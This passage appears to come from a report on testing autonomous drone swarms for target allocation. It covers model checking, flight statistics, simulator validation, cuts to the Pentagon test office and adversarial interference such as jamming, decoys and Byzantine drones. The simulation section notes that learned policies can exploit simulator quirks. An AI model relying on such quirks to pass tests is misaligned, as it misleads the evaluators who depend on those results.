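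Another abstraction counts the drones in each state without tracking which drone is which. If each of ten drones can be searching, waiting, attacking or returning, there are 4^10 combinations, slightly more than a million. If only the totals matter, there are 286. The model then records that three drones are attacking, but not whether two of them are attacking the same tank, so engineers could not use it to check the fourth property.

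Dividing the map into cells also loses information. If each cell is 500 metres wide, two drones in the same cell could be side by side or 700 metres apart, and both cases are the same state in the model. Engineers can allow for this by assuming the worst case in each cell, but the model may then show violations that could never happen in flight.

Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely a violation is, which is useful when no system could satisfy the property every time. In the two-drone example with independent failures, it would give the 6.4 per cent chance that a conflict lasts more than three seconds. An official could compare that figure with a limit, but would no longer have a guarantee. The calculation also needs a probability for every uncertain step, which somebody has to measure or guess. The model can still grow too large to check. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022)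 refers to experiments with models that closely matched the robots' actual control software, in which the method was feasible only for fewer than four robots.

### The Bristol cloakroom study

Different methods have different weaknesses, so engineers often combine them and check whether the results agree. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, did this at the University of Bristol with a small version of the robot cloakroom. Five robots wandered at random around an arena 3.7 metres square, looking for three carriers to take to a deposit area.

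The main safety rule was to keep a fire exit clear. No robot was allowed to enter a red zone in front of the exit, and no more than one could be in an amber zone around it. The researchers used four methods:

| Method | Amount of testing |
|---|---|
| Simple simulation | 1,000 runs of 200 seconds |
| Detailed simulation with realistic physics | 10 runs of 200 seconds |
| Probabilistic model checking | About 55 properties |
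| Physical robots | 5 runs of 200 seconds |

All four methods found that the robots broke the rule. This is only weak evidence that the methods are reliable, because the robots moved at random and had no instruction to avoid the exit, so any useful method would have detected a violation. A harder test would give the robots a way to avoid the exit, such as the radio beacon the researchers suggest, and then check whether all four methods agree that the rule holds.

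The detailed simulation underestimated the problem. A robot was in the red zone for an average of 46 seconds per run in the simulation, compared with 73 seconds in the physical trials. More than one robot was in the amber zone for 11 seconds in the simulation and 44 seconds in the trials, so an official who relied on the simulation would have expected only a quarter of the actual time.

The physical results are also uncertain. There were only five trials, and the tracking cameras sometimes failed to detect the robots, once for almost 23 seconds. Random movement alone would cause some variation between sets of trials. Abeywickrama and colleagues considered it too expensive to run enough physical trials to find out how much of the difference would remain.

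The model checking was also less independent than the comparison suggests. The researchers built the formal models from averaged simulation data, so errors in the simulations carried over into them. In the model based on the detailed simulation, a robot was in the red zone in 46 of 200 one-second steps, the same as the simulation's average. In the model based on the simple simulation, the figure was only 14. Checking every path through these models shows what follows from the simulation data but cannot show how real robots differ from simulated ones.

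The formal work did help to find design problems. The verification engineers noticed that the simple simulation had no separate state for dropping off a carrier, and the designers added one. The analysis also showed that the simulated robots spent more time avoiding obstacles than doing their jobs, and the researchers warned that the robots could end up endlessly moving out of each other's way. For a drone swarm, finding such problems while engineers are still writing the software could be more useful than a certificate at the end.

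### What a proof covers

A proof covers only what the engineers included in the model, and it holds only under the stated assumptions. Within those limits, it is stronger than any number of test flights because it covers rare combinations of conditions that testers would never think to try. A proof about an auction algorithm can even hold for any number of drones.

Proofs usually leave out sensors and labels. In a proof of the first property, a target is an entry in a list. If the software mistakes a tractor for a listed tank, as in the earlier barn example, the drone's target is still on the operator's list, and the proof remains valid. A proof that covered this case would need a mathematical definition of what a tank looks like to a camera in every light and under every kind of cover, which nobody has.

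The proof about the recall also assumes that the hardware works. It fails if a drone's clock runs slow, or if the software gives the order to stop but a jammed control surface prevents the drone from turning. The code also may not match the model, since engineers generally write the two separately. For a learned policy, they may have to model a network with too many possible inputs to explore, or prove only that some simpler piece of software rejects the policy's forbidden choices.

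Phillips and colleagues found such gaps in test flights of a method that lets drones predict and avoid collisions as they fly (a later section covers checks of this kind). The underlying theory already existed, and the software had worked in a simulator with a perfect radio network. Outdoors, about 40 per cent of the messages went missing, and two of the eight drones had much longer worst-case delays than the rest, although all eight had the same hardware and software. One calculation with a limit of 5 milliseconds took up to 16, because before each round the published algorithm checked only that some time remained, not that there was enough to finish the round.

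The researchers corrected the timing and used the measurements to work out how often the drones should send messages. The system detected all 140 collisions that the researchers tried to cause, on average 3.2 seconds in advance. This result is encouraging, though it concerns collisions and not the choice of targets. Few other methods have had such a test. In the team's survey of 330 papers on controlling, verifying or managing swarms, only 8 per cent included outdoor experiments, and only 1 per cent used more than three drones.

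An official who receives a proof should therefore ask for its assumptions and the measurements behind each of them. In the two-drone example, testers would have to work on the kind of ground where the swarm will fight and record how many claims in a row fail to arrive. If at most two in a row fail on a flat range but up to eight fail behind a ridge, the three-second guarantee holds only on the range.

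## What trials, test ranges and simulation can show

Testers have to fly drones behind a ridge to find out how many messages in a row fail there. Flights can show that an assumption shared by every engineer on a project is wrong, which a proof built on that assumption cannot do. But each flight covers only one set of conditions, and testers need a surprisingly large number of flights.

### How many clean flights are enough

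Suppose a swarm fails in a fraction p of its missions, where a failure might be an attack on something that was never on the operator's list. Its chance of completing n missions without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p need enough flights to give a swarm with that rate at most a 5 per cent chance of a clean record:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

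| Highest failure rate allowed | Flights needed with no failures | Flights needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Before they start, testers have to decide how many failures to allow. Suppose they plan for 299 flights with no failures, see a failure on flight 250 and then decide to continue to 473 flights, allowing that one failure. A swarm that fails on average once in 100 missions now has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5 per cent to about 7.6 per cent.

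A swarm that meets the requirement can also fail the test. One that fails once in 200 missions, half the permitted rate of 1 in 100, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 missions without a failure. A failed test therefore doesn't prove that the swarm is worse than required.

Testers can learn more from each flight by measuring a quantity, such as how many seconds the swarm takes to hand over a lost drone's target. Thirty flights might give a good estimate of the average time. They give much less information about the slowest handover in 1,000, unless the testers assume that rare cases follow the same pattern as common ones.

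### Ten drones, one trial

If ten drones fly together 30 times without a failure, the flights count as 30 trials, which support a failure-rate limit of roughly 1 in 10. The testers want to know how well the swarm divides its targets, and each flight produces one division, or a short series of closely related ones. Counting each drone separately would give 300 trials and a limit of 1 in 100, but the formula multiplies the chances of separate successes, which is only right if the trials are independent. Ten drones in one flight share their software, target list, weather and radio network. If a lost message sends drone 3 to the wrong tank, the right choice for the other nine may change too.

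A flight can count as more trials for other questions, such as how often motors fail. Motor failures in different drones may be almost independent, so a flight of ten drones could come close to ten trials of the motors. Statisticians measure this dependence with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the drones in a flight fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. A flight of m drones counts as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) trials. With ten drones and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 1.8 trials.

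Counting each drone's flight as an independent trial can understate the risk of a group failure. The collision experiments by Phillips and colleagues comprised 140 outdoor flights by individual drones, but only six flights of the full eight-drone swarm. Six flights without a group failure can't rule out a failure rate as high as 39 per cent of missions. Treating the 140 flights as independent trials would put that limit at about 2 per cent.

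### Flights over the wrong ground

The formula is also valid only if the test flights are a random sample of the missions the swarm will fly in service. Suppose a swarm never fails over open ground but fails in one mission out of five near a ridge. It could complete 299 or even 10,000 flights over a flat range without a failure. A unit flying only near ridges would then see 20 times the failure rate that the 299 flights seemed to rule out.

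Testers cannot fly in every combination of conditions. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual mainly for government testers, lists dozens of factors that can vary, from sun angle, snow and vegetation to pedestrians, wildlife and friendly units. It estimates that these could easily combine into billions or trillions of cases. Fifteen factors with five settings each give about 30 billion combinations.

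The manual's main solution is statistical test design, which means choosing combinations of settings so that testers learn as much as possible from each flight. The following example has three factors with two settings each, which makes eight combinations.

| Flight | Ground | Radio | Drones still flying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open | Good | Eight |
| 2 | Open | Poor | Six |
| 3 | Ridge | Good | Six |
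| 4 | Ridge | Poor | Eight |

These four flights include every pair of settings, so they should expose any fault that always appears when two particular settings are combined. The method saves more flights as the number of factors grows. Ten factors with two settings each make 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen flights can cover every pair of settings.

The four flights leave out the combination of a ridge, a poor radio and only six drones, which a swarm of eight would face just after losing two drones behind a ridge. Engineers who suspect trouble there have to add that flight. Flying each combination only once also reveals little about how often a failure happens, and repeating a combination to find out leaves fewer flights for testing others. A programme with 299 flights can repeat one combination 299 times or try 299 combinations once each.

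The Pentagon manual also recommends Bayesian statistics, which let testers combine new results with earlier evidence. If they judge that their simulations and bench tests are worth 200 clean flights, about 100 more clean flights would be enough to meet the 1 in 100 target. But the figure of 200 is a judgement, and staff on a rushed programme have a reason to set it high.

### What a range leaves out

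Range staff have to plan for the worst thing a drone could do. A one-way attack drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour with 20 minutes of fuel left could come down anywhere within 50 kilometres if it failed to respond to a recall. Few ranges can keep people out of a circle that size, so testers add safety equipment. Phillips and colleagues gave each of their drones a second, long-range radio used only to communicate with the ground. If the fielded swarm lacks such a radio, a recall that worked on the range may fail in service.

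A jammer strong enough to block a swarm's satellite navigation can also affect airliners and telephones outside the test range, so American testers need clearance from civil authorities before they use one. Yet a swarm may well have to fly without satellite navigation. The Department of Defense gives the example of a surveillance aircraft that was designed to rely on GPS in a minor conflict but has to serve in a larger war where GPS is unavailable.

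Testers who cannot jam signals can switch off the receivers or have the software discard messages. This shows how the allocation software reacts to a clean loss of signal, but real interference may leave a receiver working intermittently or reporting the wrong position.

Cost limits the number of aircraft and flights. If each flight used up eight drones at the $35,000 price of a LUCAS, the drones alone would cost about $84 million for 299 flights and about $840 million for 2,995. Testers can avoid most of this expense by having the drones turn away before impact, but then they can't learn what the swarm does when smoke hides a target or how well it judges whether a burning tank needs a second strike.

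Test targets also differ from real ones. The inflatable tanks at Camp Blanding could not drive behind cover, and they had no crews to climb out. Testers cannot responsibly fly an armed swarm over real bystanders, so they have to use dummies or fly unarmed drones over volunteers. Enemy behavior is also hard to imitate, because the Pentagon has no data on how its adversaries will behave in a future war, and those adversaries conceal their plans and tactics.

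Testers learn little from a flight, however realistic, if they cannot reconstruct what happened. To explain why drone 3 went to target A, they need to know which messages each drone had received when it chose. If two drones' clocks differ by half a second, the logs may show one drone receiving a bid before the other sent it. *Transforming the Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), an article from the US National Security Agency, warns that ranges may lack the instruments to analyse such behaviour. It proposes that the drones keep a shared electronic ledger that establishes the order of events. The ledger would use the drones' own communications, so testers would have to check that keeping it did not change the swarm's behaviour.

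The same article argues that nobody can repeat a test of several cooperating machines under identical conditions, because light, weather, background noise and message delays all change. If a swarm fails once and then succeeds after a correction, the testers cannot be sure the correction made the difference. Good records help, since engineers can replay the original messages to the new software on the ground.

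Secrecy and commercial rights restrict who can use those records. A swarm's sensors and radio links may have different levels of classification, each with its own facilities, and companies may refuse to share data they regard as proprietary. Porter and colleagues report that such refusals have already kept testers from seeing into several otherwise transparent systems.

### Swarms in the air

Published research offers few flights to learn from. Phillips and colleagues surveyed five years of papers from four robotics and control conferences. The percentages they reported work out to about 26 papers with any outdoor experiments and about three that flew more than three drones. The survey leaves out journals, company tests and secret military work, so armed forces may have much better evidence, but outsiders cannot check it.

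*Live-Fly, Large-Scale Field Experimentation for Large Numbers of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (Chung, Clement and colleagues, 2016) describes a larger flight, in which 50 drones took off, flew and landed autonomously. But managing 50 take-offs and landings is a different problem from dividing 50 drones among targets.

Target allocation was part of a contest in which the Georgia Tech Research Institute (2017) and the Naval Postgraduate School flew two drone swarms against each other over a military test facility in southern California. The institute calls it the first live engagement of its kind. According to Route Fifty's *Teaching drones to dogfight* (2017), each drone at first chased the nearest opponent. In later tests, the researchers tried better ways of assigning targets so that two or three drones would not pursue the same opponent. One of the researchers said that the drones with more complex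 tactics made better use of their resources.

This is one of the few public accounts of different allocation rules in live flight, but the judgement comes from the developers, and a few flights can't show whether one rule is better or the difference was due to chance. If a new rule raised the share of successful missions from 50 to 70 per cent, a large improvement, testers would need about 90 flights with each rule to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

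*Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Combs, 2019), a thesis from the US Air Force Institute of Technology, tested a swarming algorithm with computer models, simulation and real flights. The modest flight test took two days and produced thirteen sets of data, each from three drones. The distance between drones differed from the ideal by 5.61 metres on average and 0.27 metres in the best case. The drones broke the spacing limits less than 6.39 per cent of the time overall and 0.43 per cent of the time in the best case. A developer who showed an official only the best flight would make the algorithm look about 20 times more precise than it was on average.

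Combs also found that 4.94 per cent of messages between the three drones went missing. Phillips and colleagues, using eight drones, lost about 40 per cent. According to the earlier proof, two drones would resolve a conflict within three seconds unless three claims in a row failed. If losses are independent, that happens in about one conflict in 8,300 at Combs's rate, compared with one in 16 at the 40 per cent rate, as calculated earlier. An engineer who relied on the figure from the three-drone flights could therefore underestimate the chance of failure in a larger swarm by a factor of about 500.

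The thesis was about spacing and did not test target allocation. Thirteen clean flights would support an upper limit on the failure rate of only about 1 in 5. A limit of 1 in 100 would require 299 clean flights, and 1 in 1,000 would require 2,995. At Combs's pace of thirteen flights in two days, those would take 46 and 461 days. Swarm Forge allows 90 days for a package. A team that flew every day at that pace could complete 585 flights, enough for the 1 in 100 limit but not the 1 in 1,000, and only if it never changed the software.

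### The same software in a simulated world

Simulation largely removes the limit on numbers. In a software-in-the-loop test, the program that will fly the drones runs on ordinary computers. A simulator sends it positions, camera reports and messages, then moves the simulated drones in response to its commands. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the program runs on the drones' own computers, which can reveal calculations that take too long.

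Georgia Tech Research Institute's *Swarm vs. Swarm* reports that hundreds or thousands of simulated runs can be completed in the time of one flight test. Even at normal speed, 100 computers could run 2,995 missions of 20 minutes each in about ten hours. Speeding up the simulation would save more time, but the Department of Defense warns that some autonomy software works only in real time and may behave unrealistically at higher speeds.

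Testers can also put ambulances, school buses and crowds into a simulation without endangering anyone. If the software sends two drones to an ambulance, testers can repeat the run with the ambulance 50 metres further away, or with one lost message delivered, and see what changes. They could never hold everything else constant on a range.

The Pentagon often mixes real and simulated parts in what it calls live, virtual and constructive testing. The live parts use real equipment in real places. In the virtual parts, real people operate simulated equipment, and in the constructive parts the people are simulated too. Anduril's demonstration in Texas, where real jets intercepted a simulated fighter, was a simple example.

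A test could put eight real drones on the same network as 42 simulated ones and give them 20 simulated tanks to divide among themselves. The real drones would face actual wind, navigation errors and radio losses. But the simulated drones would receive every message unless someone programmed them to miss some, so the swarm might communicate better than 50 real drones would.

*Test and Evaluation of Autonomy for Air Platforms* (Livermore and Leonard, 2020), a US Air Force handbook, describes running tests as the community's biggest challenge with autonomy. Besides mixed testing, it recommends surrogate aircraft, which carry the software in place of the intended aircraft. A team might test a one-way attack drone's allocation software on cheap quadcopters. But a quadcopter can stop and turn on the spot, so it could accept a late change of target that a fixed-wing drone at full speed could not.

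The Pentagon's research agency DARPA combined simulation with live trials in a programme called OFFSET, which aimed at swarms of 250 or more small air and ground robots. According to Aerospace Testing International's *US defense sector launches open test bed for swarming drones* (2018), teams were to develop tactics in a virtual environment based on computer games and on a physical testbed. Each round of development was to end with live experiments. Teams could discard poor tactics at little expense, then use the live experiments to find where the simulation had been wrong.

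### How testers check a simulator

Testers need to validate a simulator before anyone relies on its results. They write down its predictions for a mission, fly the mission, and compare. If the results differ from the predictions, engineers can adjust the model, but they then need new flights to check it, because the adjusted model will match the flights they used to adjust it.

Testers need to compare the spread of simulated and real results as well as their averages, as the Department of Defense advises. Suppose the simulator and the real swarm both take four seconds on average to hand over a lost drone's target, and the limit is five seconds. If both sets of times follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds in the simulator and 1.5 seconds in the real swarm, about 2 per cent of the simulated handovers will be late, compared with about 25 per cent of the real ones.

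Validating a simulator for one use also does not validate it for others. A simulator that predicts flight paths to within a metre may still be wrong about radio links or omit smoke. In the Bristol cloakroom study, a detailed simulation with realistic physics predicted only a quarter of the crowding the researchers measured near the fire exit.

Simulators are most useful for studying rare failures, but their predictions about rare failures are also the hardest to validate. Suppose a simulator predicts one wrong attack in 1,000 missions, and testers check this with 30 live flights. They have a 97 per cent chance of seeing no wrong attack if the prediction is right, and a 74 per cent chance if the true rate is ten times higher. Thirty flights without a wrong attack are therefore only weak evidence that the simulator is right.

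The practical alternative is to validate the parts separately. Testers can measure radio losses on hundreds of flights by single drones, and test the classifier on thousands of recorded images. They then have to assume that the simulator combines the parts correctly, which is a substantial assumption because many of a swarm's worst failures come from how the parts interact.

### A million runs of the same mistake

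More runs reduce only one of the two kinds of error in a simulation. In rough terms:

total error ≈ bias + noise / √N

More simulation runs reduce the effect of noise, the random variation between runs, but they do not reduce bias, the difference between the simulated world and the real one.

If the simulator drops 40 per cent of messages independently at random, three claims in a row fail in 6.4 per cent of conflicts, the figure given earlier. A million simulated conflicts would establish this figure to within about 0.05 percentage points. But if a real drone behind a ridge loses every message for 20 seconds at a time, the true figure might be 25 per cent. More runs would make the testers more confident in the 6.4 per cent figure without correcting the assumption that messages fail independently.

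If a simulator models the radio incorrectly, a second simulator that uses the same radio model will not expose the mistake. Comparing simulated tests with live tests on a flat range may also miss it, because the model may be accurate on flat ground. Learned policies make the problem worse because they may come to rely on peculiarities of the simulator they trained in. For example, a policy may learn to always send one final message because the simulator never loses it. If testers use the same simulator, the policy will do well by relying on the same peculiarity.

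Testers can reduce the danger by varying the simulation model as well as the mission. They might run the swarm with 10, 40 and 70 per cent of radio messages lost, at random and in bursts, and see whether it still divides its targets sensibly. The Pentagon manual calls an automated version of this domain randomisation. It can reveal only problems that arise from conditions in the simulator, so varying the radio settings will not reveal a problem with smoke if the simulator has no smoke.

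Random simulation runs can miss rare failures. If a combination of events has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in each run, 10,000 random runs have only a 1 per cent chance of including it. Search programs steer each new run towards whatever made the previous one worse, such as longer delays or closer vehicles. They can find a rare failure quickly, but because the runs are chosen to make failure more likely, the share that fail no longer shows how often the swarm would fail in service.

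Porter and colleagues concluded that some systems are too dangerous to test live and too difficult to simulate credibly. They propose treating such systems like junior doctors. Armed forces would first field only the least risky capability, under supervision, while the software recorded what it would have done with the riskier ones. A swarm might fly reconnaissance missions and log which drone it would have sent to attack each vehicle. The software would make these choices in real terrain and weather, with real civilians present. The log could not show how people and vehicles would react after the first strike, so it would test the initial division of targets better than later ones.

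### What the Pentagon's manual leaves open

The Department of Defense recommends alternating between broad and realistic tests. Fast simulation and mathematical analysis cover many conditions, then a few live or mixed tests repeat some of those cases to check whether the results agree. For example, if the simulator predicts trouble when a swarm loses two drones near a ridge, testers would fly that case next. If the flight goes differently, they would correct the simulator before relying on its other predictions.

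This is a sensible way to use scarce flights, but the department acknowledges that it lacks much of the equipment needed. It describes the existing test infrastructure as outdated because it was built for older kinds of weapon. Simulation tools for realistic tests of autonomous systems, and the infrastructure for testing those systems safely, are undeveloped or "in their infancy". Most of the few existing tools belong to a single programme, so the next programme may have to build its own.

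The Pentagon also has no established standards for testing whether an autonomous system meets its five ethical principles for AI, which include being reliable and governable. The manual gives the example of a system that commanders urgently want for an operation. Testers have not tried it in some of the expected conditions and have already seen several cases of unintended behaviour, but using it immediately might save lives. The manual leaves open whether using it would be ethical.

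The manual is also only guidance, so a programme that flew a swarm ten times over flat ground would not violate it, though the programme might have trouble meeting the testing requirements in Directive 3000.09. An independent reviewer would have to notice that ten flights were too few.

### Fewer people to judge the tests

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees operational testing of the most important American weapons. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over inadequate testing. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* describes how Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office in May 2025 to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and to end its contractor support. The contractor was the Institute for Defense Analyses, which published the testing guide by Porter and colleagues.

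In his order, Hegseth called some of the office's work redundant and said it slowed the delivery of the best weapons to the forces, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. CBS News put the office's annual cost at about $377 million.

In 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined how the cuts affected the test office. That August, Senator Warren's office (2026) published a letter to Hegseth that draws on the audit. The signatories, members of the armed services committees, oppose the cuts, but the figures are GAO's. The test office's authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 and the programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173, so the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about two to almost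 six. Some staff took on weapons outside their expertise, and for roughly two months they lacked access to the test data that the contractor had managed. GAO concluded that the reductions "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight", in a passage quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

The office is even less likely to oversee cheap swarms if the Pentagon buys them through fast-track programmes, which skip some of the usual steps. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to oversee more of these programmes, but by February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110. In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), GAO raises the question of whether Congress should explicitly require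 the office to oversee fast-track and classified programmes.

Hegseth's complaint about slow testing has some basis. In December 2025, GAO found that the Pentagon's policies for most of its weapons spending largely left out good practices such as involving testers early. Testers who join before the design is fixed can ask for a recorder in every drone, which may not fit later. But the staff cuts make it harder to involve testers early.

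The Pentagon separately proposed the two-thirds budget cut reported by the Arms Control Association in its latest budget request. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties, and the letter's signatories argue that it is not doing so. The staff cuts were still in force in mid-August 2026. The budget cut was not yet final in mid-November because Congress had not settled the defence spending bill.

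The office's unclassified annual reports had also disappeared from its website by the end of July. They described how major weapons had performed in testing and which faults still needed fixing. Without them, people outside the Pentagon have a harder time finding out how many flights a weapon made, or over what terrain.

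## Testing against opponents who adapt

A programme that flew 2,995 test missions over varied ground without a failure would have evidence for a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, as long as missions in war resemble the tests. An adaptive opponent, meaning an enemy who watches how the swarm behaves and chooses conditions that make it fail, will try to make wartime missions differ from the tests.

### A ridge, a flat battery and an enemy

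A swarm of eight drones can lose two of them for different reasons. The environment may be harsh, as when a ridge blocks their radios, but the ridge is the same whatever software the swarm runs. Their batteries may fail at random, at a rate testers can estimate. Or an enemy may have singled out those two drones because the swarm copes worst without them. That loss depends on the allocation software, since the enemy might have singled out a different pair if the software had used a different rule.

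Suppose two of the eight drones relay all messages between two groups of three. Eight drones form 28 pairs, so two random failures have a 1 in 28 chance of disabling both relays. An enemy who can recognise the relays may try to disable both on every mission. Testers who switch off drones at random would report that the swarm usually keeps working. In a simulator, they could instead switch off each of the 28 pairs in turn and report the worst result.

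Some published work on resilience covers only random failure. The search-and-rescue swarm in *Market-Based Replanning for Safety-Critical UAV Swarms in Search and Rescue Missions* immediately reassigns a lost drone's tasks, and it reportedly completed 93 per cent of its missions after heavy losses. But those losses came from flat batteries and crashes, so the result is weak evidence of how the swarm would perform against an opponent who chooses which drones to disable.

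The same difference applies to faults in the software. Suppose a rare combination of positions and delays makes the swarm fail, and the combination occurs in 1 of 10,000 random cases. If an opponent can create it in a share q of missions, the failure rate becomes:

q + (1 − q) / 10,000

| Share of missions in which the opponent creates the condition | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
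| 1 per cent | 1 in 99 |
| 20 per cent | 1 in 5 |
| All | Every mission |

There is a 74 per cent chance that this fault will never appear in the 2,995 test flights. An opponent who can create the condition that triggers it in one mission out of 100 raises the failure rate about a hundredfold.

The opponent has to discover the condition first, which is slow to do by watching. Someone who observed 50 attacks would have only a 0.5 per cent chance of seeing the fault. Someone with a captured drone could look for it deliberately, much as developers do with search programs. Such programs don't show how often a swarm would fail in service, but this matters less against an opponent, because the opponent partly decides how often the condition occurs.

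### How interference reaches the allocation

Allocation software relies on lists and messages, so an opponent can affect it without tampering with the software itself. The Department of Defense warns testers that others can disrupt or block the datalinks that autonomous systems rely on, or send false data over them, and that there are few proven ways to test for this. It adds that a system with little human oversight may lack the "sanity check" an operator would normally provide.

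| Interference | Assumption that fails | Property to test |
|---|---|---|
| Lost communications | Claims reach the other drones in time | However the swarm splits, duplicated and neglected targets stay below a limit, and the drones resolve them within a set time of reconnecting |
| False positions | Position errors are random and small | One drone's wrong position changes only a limited number of assignments and never leads to a strike outside the approved area |
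| Decoys | Each object on the list is what its label indicates | A false entry draws no more than one drone, and none unless the operator selected it |
| False messages from a compromised member | Every member reports honestly | No single member can add a target or redirect more than a set number of other drones |

When communications fail, a swarm may break into groups that each work from old information. According to *CC-OPI*, these isolated groups may plan the same task twice or fail to respond to urgent tasks. Both errors need testing, because a count of duplicated attacks would not include targets that were never attacked.

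In tests by Lott and Honary, three of the methods could not cope with poor communication. When half of all messages were lost at random, they settled on a complete and lasting plan in only 9, 4 and 3 of 100 attempts. One of them, a version of the bundle algorithm, reached a complete plan in 35 attempts but kept it in only 9, so testers who stopped at the first complete plan would have overestimated its success rate almost fourfold.

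The simulator did not single out important messages to drop, and in the simulated missions it never dropped the messages that prevent collisions. That exemption makes sense for comparing allocation methods, but an opponent would not spare those messages.

Developers can also prepare a swarm for poor communications. *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* (2026), a review, cites one study in which coordination policies trained under simulated jamming achieved a 40 per cent higher mission success rate under jamming than traditional protocols. The gain may shrink if an enemy's jamming differs from the simulated kind. The review also describes swarms that coordinate without messages, which makes their coordination immune to jamming but less efficient. Such a swarm would still need a link to its operator to receive a recall, and an opponent could interfere with that link.

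False positions defeat methods designed for ordinary navigation errors. Sun and Escamilla's method samples points around each estimated position, which helps only if the errors are random. If someone has shifted the reported position by several kilometres, all the samples will be in the wrong place. They may still agree with one another, so the method could report high confidence in a bad assignment.

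On the test range described earlier, the best division of three drones between targets A (10 points) and B (6 points) destroys 10.5 points on average. If the list also contains a decoy that the classifier values at 10, the best division sends one drone to each object and destroys an average of 8 points of real value. With two such decoys, the drones go to A and both decoys and destroy an average of only 5 points, less than half of 10.5. The software has still found the best division for the list it received. A guarantee of at least half the best score would not have prevented this loss, because it applies to the values on the list, including the decoys' false ones.

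### Four drones to outvote one

A compromised drone is harder to deal with than a lost one because it can send conflicting information to the others. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault, after *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease worked out when the honest members of a group can still agree. They used the example of generals camped around a city who communicate by messenger and have traitors among them.

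The difficulty already appears with three drones. Suppose a lead drone orders drones 1 and 2 to attack the same target together, either A or B. Drone 1 receives the order "A", but drone 2 reports that its own order was "B". There are two possible explanations:

- **Drone 2 is dishonest.** The leader ordered A, and drone 1 should obey.
- **The leader is dishonest.** It sent A to one drone and B to the other, and the two honest drones should settle on the same target.

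Drone 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so it cannot tell which case it is in. If it always obeys the leader, a dishonest leader can send the honest drones to different targets. If it follows drone 2 instead, a dishonest drone 2 can make it disobey an honest leader.

A fourth drone solves the problem. Each of the three followers sends the others the order it received, and each acts on the majority. If the leader is honest and orders A, and drone 3 falsely reports B, drones 1 and 2 each count two reports of A against one of B. If the leader is dishonest and sends A, A and B, the three honest followers all count two for A and attack together.

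In general, a swarm needs at least 3f + 1 members to reach agreement when up to f of them may be dishonest. A swarm of 3f or fewer can be split into three groups of at most f members each. Any one of these groups might be entirely dishonest, so the groups would have the same problem as the three drones.

A swarm of eight can therefore tolerate two dishonest members, since tolerating three would require ten drones. If the enemy shoots down two and the other six remove them from the membership list, those six can tolerate only one. A drone that has gone silent counts as faulty until the others agree to remove it, so two honest drones out of contact behind a ridge can leave a swarm of eight unable to tolerate any dishonest members.

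Agreement also takes a lot of communication. The classical method for two dishonest members among eight needs three rounds and 259 messages (7 + 42 + 210) to agree on one statement by one drone. If each of the eight drones has to share a bid, the total is 2,072 messages. Later methods need fewer, but the traffic will still be a noticeable load for a small swarm with weak radios.

The classical proof also assumes that every message arrives. Phillips and colleagues calculated that sending a message five times gives it a 99 per cent chance of delivery. At that rate, all 259 messages would arrive only about 7 per cent of the time if losses were independent. The drones might still agree after a few losses, because a missing message only makes its sender look faulty, but each such sender counts towards the limit on dishonest members.

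Lamport and colleagues showed that when members sign their messages and nobody can forge the signatures, the honest members can agree however many others are dishonest. In the three-drone example, each follower could pass on the leader's signed order, and two contradictory orders with the same signature would expose the leader. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of risks to robots, cites work that found that task allocation for robot teams lacked both authentication and guarantees against Byzantine faults. An approving official can therefore ask early on whether the drones sign their messages. But a captured drone still holds its own key, so it can send false claims with a valid signature.

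For numerical estimates, such as a target's position along a road, drones can limit the effect of false reports by discarding extreme values. Suppose a drone's own estimate is 101 metres, its neighbours report 100, 102, 103 and 900, and at most one of them sends false reports. The drone drops the highest value above its own and the lowest below it, then averages the rest to get 102. The report of 900 doesn't affect the average, and a false report within the normal range would change it only slightly.

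This works only if the network has enough overlapping links. *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) gives a sufficient condition for agreement but notes that it is hard to check because the number of combinations to examine grows very quickly. In a swarm, the links also change as the drones move. The method also can't decide which drone attacks which target, because it relies on averaging and a choice between target A and target B can't be averaged.

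### One dishonest taxi among 36

Drones can agree on something false. If a compromised drone falsely reports that it is next to a tank, and every other drone receives the same report, the consensus method will work as designed and still produce a wrong assignment.

*Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (Francos, Garces and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage that false position reports can do in a simulated taxi fleet. A central server assigned vehicles to passengers, using demand patterns from real San Francisco taxis. The fleet included 35 honest vehicles, roughly the minimum needed to keep up with demand over two simulated days. The dishonest vehicles reported false positions and did not collect their assigned passengers.

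A single dishonest vehicle, less than 3 per cent of the fleet, was enough to make the fleet's costs keep growing. Being far below the one-third limit for Byzantine faults did not protect the fleet, because that limit applies when vehicles must agree with each other, and here the server made all the assignments.

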